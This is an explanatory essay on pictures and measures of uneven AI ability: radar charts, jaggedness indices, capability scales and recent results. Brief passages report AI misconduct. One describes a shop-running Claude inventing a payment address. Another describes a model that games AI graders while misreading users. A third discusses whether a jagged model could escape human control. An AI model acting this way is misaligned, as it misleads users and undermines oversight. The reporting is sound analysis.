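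The forecast with the most distant date made people more worried about losing jobs within ten years than the one with the nearest date did. Menon and Zhang suspect that many people did not believe the 2026 forecast. With all three dates combined, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a modest rise in concern about unemployment. A chart might be more convincing than a paragraph because it looks like evidence, but readers could find a very steep curve implausible. The survey is now more than two years old, and people have since seen AI do much more.

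Short texts don't easily change experts' views either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated statements about AI risk before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly.

The wording of a question can make a far bigger difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was instead when every human occupation could be fully automated, the 50% point was 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. A chart with a line marked "human level" may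 similarly lead people to expect an earlier date than a chart that lists nurses, plumbers and teachers, even if both describe the same machine.

Survey results can also be reported as answers to a question that wasn't asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a survey that asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, which can be very different. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

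### An experiment on pictures of AI progress

If these results carry over to pictures of AI, people should make different mistakes with each kind of picture, and an experimenter could test this with simple questions.

| Picture | Likely effect on readers | Question to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | They expect an AI that is strong at hard tasks to be strong at easy ones | This model beats most people at mathematics. Will it also beat them at running a shop? |
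| Curve on a linear axis | They notice the latest jump but expect too little further growth | What will the record be in two years? |
| Curve on a logarithmic axis | They continue the trend better but underrate recent gains | Which of these two models added more hours to the record? |
| Blob or star | They see that the AI has both strengths and weaknesses | Which of these six jobs would you give to the AI? |

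The prediction about the logarithmic axis has the best support, because Romano and colleagues tested almost the same question and found a large effect. The prediction about the ladder depends on combining research on evolution diagrams with research on AI mistakes. The prediction about the blob is the least certain, since none of these experiments used an outline to represent ability. Seeing a blob could make readers more careful about where they use AI, or it could convince them that AI can do nearly everything people can.

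To isolate the effect of the drawing, an experimenter would need to base every picture on the same results, such as the scores of several successive models on six tasks. A ladder can show only an average of those scores, so its readers would get less information than readers of the other pictures. One group should see that average as a plain number. If they make the same mistakes as the ladder group, the cause is the missing detail and not the drawing. Another group would see a table of all the scores, and another would see nothing. Half of each picture group would see a version that stops at the present, and the other half would see one that continues into the future, as Aschenbrenner's and Pueyo's do. Comparing the halves would help show whether readers are just repeating the illustrator's forecast.

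Participants would then predict the next model's score on each task and earn money for accuracy once the model came out. Predictions for the weak tasks would be the most informative, because Pueyo's blob and Fraser's star differ there. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 paper, uses item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index, to examine whether people think of an AI as having one general ability or several separate ones. Researchers could analyse these predictions the same way. Questions about attitudes should come before any test of comprehension, as in Romano's experiment, so that the test doesn't prompt people to study the picture more closely than they normally would. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

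The experiment would need about 385 people in each group, or roughly 2,700 for seven groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers. Attitudes seem to move much less, and detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would take nearly 1,600 people per group, or about 11,000 in all.

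## Radar charts, ability profiles and measures of unevenness

Pueyo's blob and Fraser's star show that AI is uneven, but not which abilities are strong and which are weak. A capability profile shows this by giving a system's score on each ability separately. People often draw one as a radar chart, in which each ability has a labelled spoke, a mark on the spoke shows the score, and straight lines join neighbouring marks into a closed outline. The outline looks much like Fraser's star, but it is plotted from test scores.

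### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

A radar chart near the start of *A Definition of AGI* shows GPT-4 and GPT-5. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published the paper in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Max Tegmark. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of mental ability. They break mental ability into ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from over a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

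| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
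| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-5 gained seven points in on-the-spot reasoning and six each in mathematics and auditory processing, but none in speed or either kind of long-term memory. All four of its points for retrieval come from producing ideas and words fluently, and it got none of the four available for avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

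*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth. Psychologists had already settled the list of abilities, so a developer can't pass by picking the ones a model is good at. But the definition leaves open whether performing well when a person prompts it is enough for an AI to qualify.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A model with no long-term memory can seem to remember a project if its user pastes all the documents into every conversation. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks. A search engine similarly hides a model's inability to recall facts reliably. Burnell and colleagues count tools as part of the system, so they would presumably give credit for the search engine.

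This chart cannot show superhuman ability, because every spoke ends at 10 points. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics, and a model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same score. In the example with six invented scores, capping each score at the human's 5 would give the AI 23 points out of 30, or 77%, even though its uncapped average was higher than the human's. The cap is useful for checking whether an AI has every ability an educated adult has, but it prevents the chart from showing how far ahead the AI is at anything.

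The total has the usual weighting problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a score of 90% on speed adds nine points to the total even if the AI remembers nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

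The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the chart has no official outline for 2026 models. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition consists of task descriptions with examples instead of a fixed set of questions. For the same reason, different graders may reach different totals, as the paper acknowledges.

### Why the area depends on the order

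Readers may take a larger outline as a sign of a more capable AI, but its area depends partly on the order of the spokes. Two neighbouring spokes and the line between their marks form a triangle. Its area is half the product of the two scores, multiplied by the sine of the angle between the spokes. For *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the whole outline has an area of

½ × sin(360° / n) × (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + sₙs₁).

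A high score therefore adds a lot of area next to another high score and little next to a low one. Here are the six invented scores in two different orders:

| Scores in order around the circle | Sum of neighbouring products | Area compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 150 | 1 |
| AI, strong tasks together: 10, 9, 9, 4, 3, 1 | 232 | 1.55 |
| AI, strong and weak alternating: 10, 1, 9, 3, 9, 4 | 149 | 0.99 |

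The AI looks much more capable than the human in one order and slightly less capable in the other. Six tasks can go around a circle in 60 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and no order is the correct one. *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* makes the same objection to charts that compare places. Reordering the indicators can reverse the places' ranking, and even whether a place seems to have improved or declined over time.

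The effect is large for GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the abilities in the order of the first table, GPT-4 fills 9.6% of the full shape and GPT-5 fills 37.3%, so the area almost quadruples while the total score roughly doubles. Reordering the same ten scores could put GPT-4 as low as 1.4% or as high as 12.4%. The low figure is possible because GPT-4 has four zeros, and a good score between two zeros is drawn as a line with no area. The table sensibly places general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics side by side, but these are also GPT-5's three best abilities, so the grouping happens to enlarge its area.

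In an origami plot, the order of the spokes does not affect the area. The plot adds a point between each pair of neighbouring spokes, at a fixed distance from the centre, so each score forms a separate spike. The area is proportional to the sum of the scores, which makes it a composite index. On the six invented tasks, the AI's area would be 1.2 times the human's in any order, the same as the ratio of their average scores, 6 and 5. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) uses origami plots to compare methods of anonymising data.

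*Radar Charts*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends radar charts for showing profiles of strengths and weaknesses, but *Off the radar*, in *Significance*, reports that many experts blacklist them. The CDC's recommendation concerns the overall shape, which also changes with the order of the spokes, though each score can still be read on its own spoke. An illustrator can at least draw less attention to the area by leaving the outline unfilled.

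### How well people read radar charts

Radar charts can be hard to read even without the problem of area. In *Making sense of PROM outcomes*, Limmen, van Muilekom and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of chart on 558 Dutch children aged 8 to 18. Each chart showed five aspects of a person's life and health, such as sleep, friends and school, and the children had to say whether the person had got better or worse from one month to another.

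| Chart | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" | Clarity rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 79% | 15% | 6% | 7.9 |
| Balloon dashboard | 61% | 22% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Lines | 58% | 24% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Radar | 41% | 23% | 37% | 5.3 |

Children gave about as many wrong answers with the radar chart as with the lines and the balloons, but twice as many said they didn't know. Not knowing is a safer failure than misreading a chart, as most people did with Romano and colleagues' logarithmic axes. Only 0.2% of the children chose the radar chart as their favourite.

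Adults who work with charts would probably do better. The children also took the test at home, where parents could have helped. The question was about change over time, but radar charts are usually recommended for showing strengths and weaknesses at one moment. This last reservation applies more strongly to *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections*, in which radar charts ranked seventh or lower on every measure. That study used them to show a single quantity changing over time, which few people would choose a radar chart to do.

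*A New Way to Look at the Data* compared radar charts with bar charts by showing 54 high-school students how British and Polish people had rated ten values, and asking them to rate the two groups' similarity from 0 to 100. The groups were very similar. Students who saw a radar chart answered 70 on average, and those who saw bar charts answered 31, but the bars had cut axes, which magnify small differences. In another experiment in the paper, adults who saw bars with full axes judged the groups about as similar as adults who saw overlapping curves did. The cut axes are therefore the most likely cause of the low ratings from students who saw bars, and an illustrator who compares an AI with people in bars should start the axis at zero.

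The order of the spokes also slightly affects how easily people can tell profiles apart. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had 15 students sort sets of 50 small star-shaped charts into groups. Each chart had eight spokes. Median accuracy was 0.69 out of 1 when dissimilar measurements were next to each other, which makes the shapes spiky, and 0.67 when the shapes were smoother. Irrelevant spokes mattered much more. Accuracy was 0.85 when all eight spokes helped to distinguish the groups, but only 0.55 when two did not. Someone drawing an AI's profile for a particular purpose should therefore leave out abilities that are irrelevant to it.

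The spiky order's advantage was largest when two spokes were irrelevant, with a median of 0.58 against 0.52, but most of the students preferred the smooth shapes. With the six invented scores, the alternating order produces a spikier shape and also makes the AI look smaller. An illustrator who chooses an order to make profiles easier to tell apart will therefore also change how capable the AI looks.

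### Google DeepMind's jaggedness profile

A profile shows an AI's scores, but readers have to judge for themselves how uneven the scores are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposes a way to measure the unevenness.

Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and as jagged only where they depart from it. The first step is to decide which abilities to compare, and the paper offers three kinds of list.

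| Kind of list | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning | Has only about ten to twenty headings, with a basis in psychology | May omit abilities that people lack, and may not predict usefulness at work |
| Practical skills, such as writing and coding | Makes sense to users, and many benchmarks already exist | Can run to 14,000 entries, and a short selection is hard to justify |
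| Tasks that people actually give to AI | Is close to the economic effects that policymakers care about | Changes with time and place, and lags behind the technology |

The next step is to put every score on a common scale. For each task, the evaluator calculates

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A z of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. The evaluator then clips the result at a limit C, such as 3, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile, which Morris and colleagues draw as bars above and below a line for the human average.

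The worked example uses two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
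| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was well above the human average at mathematics and well below it at the puzzles. Its successor was above the human average at both.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues then reduce the profile to one number, the jaggedness index J. It is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

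J = √[ (1 / N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks, zᵢ the clipped score on task *i* and z̄ the average of the clipped scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C. It measures only unevenness, so a model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything also has a J of 0.

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. On these figures, the newer model is more capable, and it is also smoother because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

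Two tasks are too few to show much about a general system, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. A different pair of tests could show the same two models becoming more jagged. The tests also have ceilings, and a model with a perfect score on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore a J of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the top score on AIME, so it could hardly extend its lead there, but it had plenty of room to improve on the puzzles. Some of the fall in J may therefore come from the mathematics test's ceiling.

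Morris and colleagues also describe the human average for mathematics as an expert average, while the one for the puzzles represents people in general. Measured against ordinary adults, who would solve few AIME problems, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still be the smoother of the two, but both would look considerably more jagged.

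Clipping keeps one extreme score from dominating the others, but it hides how extreme that score is. Suppose an AI is 30 standard deviations above people at one task and one below them at another. With C set at 3, the scores become 3 and −1, and J is 2. Without clipping, J would be 15.5. An AI that actually scores 3 and −1 also has a J of 2, although its advantage at the first task is much smaller. An AI that was four standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would have a J of 0, the value for a perfectly smooth model, because both scores would be clipped to 3.

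Some limit is still necessary, because z-scores can become enormous when people all perform about equally well. On the visual puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the three people's scores were so close together that the best model without tools would be more than 40 standard deviations below them. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). They also mention a scale based on medians, which extreme scores affect less.

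A single J can't show which abilities are strong. A model that scores 2 for hacking and −1 for judgement has the same J as one that scores −1 for hacking and 2 for judgement, so a safety team would need the full profile. Morris and colleagues worry that a model that is brilliant at coding but has little awareness of context could pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the harm. They also think a very jagged model might be less likely to escape human control, because it would need people's help with whatever it was bad at.

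They suggest that jaggedness may also be an early sign of how AI will affect jobs. A jagged AI leaves gaps for people to fill, so it is more likely to assist workers than to replace them. A smooth one might have little effect until it becomes good and cheap enough, and then replace many people quickly. They present no labour-market data to test this hypothesis.

The index also doesn't measure unevenness within a single task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models as having pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and explains that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use if people can't predict where the holes are. As with METR's success rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% on the puzzles could mean that it always solves the same 41% of them or that it has a 41% chance of solving each one, and J is the same in both cases.

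### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates what each question requires and what each model can do on the same 18 scales, in order to predict which questions a model will get right. The scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five fields of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual a question is. Nature published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

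A level of 0 means a question makes no demand of that kind, and the top level is 5 or more. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues wrote a description of each level, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

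A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained many more of the hardest questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change that score either, whereas Epoch AI estimates its index from all the models' results together.

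METR also measures ability at a 50% success rate, but it describes every task by the time people need to complete it. Only one of the 18 scales used by Zhou and colleagues is based on that time. With several scales, an evaluator can identify the demand that causes a failure. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 that faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would expect success. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on a scale where its ability is 2.

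In tests on 15 language models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. The profiles also indicated the sources of progress. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues used only text questions, so their profiles omit hearing, and few of the questions tested spatial reasoning or understanding of other people. Some of their scales also overlap heavily. They draw the profiles as radial plots, where the area of a shape depends on the order of the spokes, so comparing areas can mislead.

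### The OECD indicators and the Levels of AGI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers, who may want something simpler than 18 scales. The nine indicators cover language, dealing with other people, solving problems, creativity, critical thinking and self-monitoring, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each has five levels, the highest of which is full human equivalence. Because the indicators include physical abilities, which *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out, they are more useful than that paper for thinking about jobs.

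The levels are ordinal, so the steps may differ in size. The technical report's 32 expert authors and 25 reviewers had to rely partly on judgement because, as the OECD acknowledges, good benchmarks for the advanced levels often don't exist. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that the first version was a beta release for consultation.

In a follow-up paper, the OECD (2026) compared the indicators with the requirements of different occupations. Some jobs were most exposed to AI that handles language and reasoning, and others to robots and machine vision, a difference that a single capability score would hide. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the same paper introduces an AI Capability Gap Index, which shows that there is strong demand for a single number even among people who rate nine abilities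 separately.

*Levels of AGI*, the 2023 Google DeepMind paper, is simpler still. It sorts AI systems into a grid, with performance levels down the side and columns for narrow and general systems. A chess program can therefore be superhuman in the narrow column while a chatbot is near the bottom of the general one. In Todd's summary of the main general levels in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an "expert" AGI matches the 90th. The paper's 2025 update still placed AI one level below competent, at "emerging", though that rating predates the 2026 models.

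In their 2026 proposal, Morris and colleagues treat the general level as a floor, with spikes of higher ability rising above it. On the six invented scores, the AI's floor is 1, its score for long-term memory. Raising its arithmetic score from 10 to 100 would not change its general level. An AI with a low general level could therefore still have a large effect. Morris and colleagues expect that a system with a "competent" floor and the right spikes could replace workers in some industries well before anyone would call it an expert AGI.

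### Choosing a profile or index

The table compares these methods. An illustrator can also draw any of the profiles as a bar chart, the format children were best at reading in the experiment by Limmen and colleagues. Unlike the area of a radar chart, the area of the bars doesn't depend on the order of the abilities.

| Method | What it shows | What it hides | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar chart in *A Definition of AGI* | Which of ten mental abilities fall short of an educated adult's | Anything above that adult's level; its area also misleads | Readers who want to know what AI still lacks |
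| Jaggedness profile | How far a model is above or below people on each task | Leads and gaps beyond the limit C, and unevenness within a task | Safety teams, and users choosing a model |
| Jaggedness index J | How much a model's lead over people varies from task to task | Which abilities are strong, and how capable the model is overall | Researchers following a series of models |
| Task-demand scales | Which demands a model can meet, and why it is likely to fail at a task | How the model compares with people | Developers and firms matching models to tasks |
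| OECD indicators | Rough progress towards human level in nine areas, including physical ones | The size of each step, and anything above human level | Governments planning for education and work |
| Levels of AGI grid | The level a system reaches across the board | Strengths above the floor, and which weakness sets it | People who need a short label for overall progress |

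## What the drawings predicted and what has happened since

A capability profile describes an AI at one moment. Pueyo's blob and Fraser's star, both drawn in late 2025, also contain forecasts, which can now be checked against about a year of results.

### What would count for each drawing

Pueyo's blob and Fraser's star predict different things for AI's weak abilities. A large gain on a test AI used to fail supports the blob, and a human-level score supports it more strongly. Flat scores on AI's worst tests would support the star if AI set records on other tests in the same year.

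The choice of tests can bias this comparison in either direction. Developers can work on a weakness once critics name it, so the weaknesses that were famous in 2025 are the most likely to have shrunk. New tests have the opposite bias, because evaluators often keep only questions that current models get wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did. The fairest comparison uses the same test at both dates, but few of the weaknesses named in 2025 have such a test.

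### Four weaknesses named in 2025

In his December 2025 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick listed memory, simple visual puzzles, running a vending machine and invented facts among AI's remaining problems.

| Weakness | Result for a 2025 model | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | GPT-5: 0 points out of 10 for storing new information | No official score on the same scale |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 41% on ARC-AGI-1 (people: 64.2%) | Gemini 3 Pro: 75% on the same test. Best model without tools on Zhang and colleagues' 2026 puzzles: 10.6% (people: 96.1%) |
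| Running a shop | Claude sold goods at a loss and invented a payment address | Claude Fable 5.2 planned a plausible business but did not run it |
| Inventing facts | GPT-5: 0 points out of 4 for avoiding it | Leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly |

Only the ARC-AGI-1 scores come from the same test at both dates. The gap on that test closed quickly, which is why the jaggedness index fell between the two Gemini models. But other models released later still did very badly on Zhang and colleagues' new puzzles, so success on one kind of visual puzzle does not guarantee success on another. In *Co-Existence*, published in October, Mollick (2026) labels his map of the jagged frontier with winning an Olympiad gold medal, but also with counting the objects in a picture and knowing when to say "I don't know".

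Developers have worked around the memory problem without solving it. A model can write notes and read them in its next session, much as a person who can't form new memories might rely on a diary. The notes preserve what the model selected to record, but the model itself learns nothing. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably call this another capability contortion.

The evidence on running a shop is hard to compare. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop for its employees, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Toner recounts that a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and Claude said only that it would consider the offer. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

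*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a harder assignment, in which Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Claude considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business had any customers, partly because he worried that they would pay for a poor service. The planning is far better than in 2025, but the experiment doesn't show whether Claude can now run a business.

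### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

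The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are false. That share is

(1 − accuracy) × guessing rate.

In an example with invented accuracies, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives about six false answers per hundred questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on only 11% of the rest gives nearly seven. The guessing rate is more useful for judging whether a model admits ignorance, and the share of all questions answered falsely is more useful for judging how many errors a user will meet.

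GPT-6.2 Astra ranks just above Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's overall index, yet it guessed more than five times as often. This difference suggests that language models can avoid frequent guessing. It also means that the gap can look nearly filled or wide open, depending on which company's model an illustrator draws. An improvement in one release does not ensure a low rate in the next. In September, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model hallucinated significantly less, but two months later the model's successor guessed on most of the questions it could not answer.

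### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's lead in mathematics grew much larger over the same year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

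In early December the LessWrong author djbinder published a wider count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about sixteen times the old record.

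The spike is broad as well as long. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This suggests that AI's strength isn't mainly in searching for counterexamples, which can settle a conjecture without much theory. The count covers only problems that somebody had already posed, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose good questions.

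In the same month as the Riemann proof, Kelly and colleagues reported that leading models miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. The two results together illustrate Fraser's star very well.

### Language models in control of robots

Robotics followed a different course, and the conclusion to draw from it changed within three months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems by their odds of beating a reference system called π0. On tasks that need precision, the best system made no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026. Someone comparing the two drawings that August would have concluded that Fraser's was right about this gap. By late November, the best system's odds of beating π0 on these tasks had risen 21-fold.

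A 21-fold rise in odds is less dramatic than it sounds, because it would take a system from winning half its contests to winning 95% of them. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time also rose, from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. The two highest-ranked systems are now general language models, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

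The jump seems to have been partly a side effect of other improvements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra first stood out for making three-dimensional models of objects such as houses and circuit boards, which made people wonder whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five attempts it had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. If skill at one task carries over to another like this, some gaps may close without anyone working on them directly.

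Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven the new ability is. The firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. On each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

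GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's 61% average is a poor guide to how well it would help with housework, because results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

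### Toner's reasons for expecting gaps to last

Toner gave four reasons in October 2025 why AI might stay uneven, and the year since has been kinder to some than to others.

The best supported is that developers can train a model intensively only where they can score its answers easily. A computer can check a proof, but it is much harder to score a plan for a child's summer that has to fit several camps, the parents' dates and what the child's friends are doing. Mollick (2026) observes in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that over the 30 months to October 2026 AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems, but remained quite a bad writer of long texts. This is what one would expect from Toner's argument, because proofs are easier to check than the quality of prose.

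Training on scores can also teach a model the wrong habit. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but is bad at working out what its user wants.

Her second reason is that much of what people know at work isn't in a form that anyone can paste into a model. This is still true, but models have become better at finding context for themselves. For Mollick's imaginary business, Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. But a model can't look up which colleague to call when a form is rejected, because nobody publishes that. Missing context may also help explain why none of the models in Epoch's November test met the standard for an employee.

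Toner's third reason concerns adversaries. A scientist who uses AI for research has nobody trying to make it fail, while a shop that uses it on the open web may have thousands of people trying, and an army certainly has some. She accepts that models are getting harder to trick, but expects the difference between these settings to persist. The mathematical results and the humanoid test provide little evidence about this, since neither involved an opponent.

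The fourth reason, physical work, has weakened the most since Toner spoke, but it still applies. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments and, when they don't quite work, builds others. On her last visit to his lab, he had taped a takeaway container to one of the instruments. Robots that can't yet put a plate in a rack are far from being able to improvise like this.

### Why one weak step can hold back a job

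Mollick's explanation is about jobs more than abilities. A job with several essential steps fails if any one of them fails, so a single weak step can block the whole job until somebody fixes it. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them but only 20% of the time on the tenth. If the steps are independent, it completes the job with probability

0.99⁹ × 0.20 = 18%.

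Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise the chance of completing the whole task to only 20%, while improving the weak step to 95% would raise it to 87%. An employer could therefore see little benefit from years of progress on the strong steps, then a large one when the weak step improves.

In December 2025 Mollick suggested memory, real-time learning and physical action as possible next bottlenecks. The physical action bottleneck has since begun to ease, and Playground's year of no progress followed by a jump fits the lurching progress he described. This is only modest support for his view, because he didn't say which bottleneck would ease first or when.

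The gaps that Mollick notices have also changed. In November he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors in its work, but the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The AI fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them itself.

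Mollick concludes that the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of Fable when it can consult sources and other agents check its claims, as with the Auden course. Artificial Analysis's guessing rates and Kelly and colleagues' exam show that it is not yet true of leading models in general.

### Mitchell's "Jagged Intelligence"

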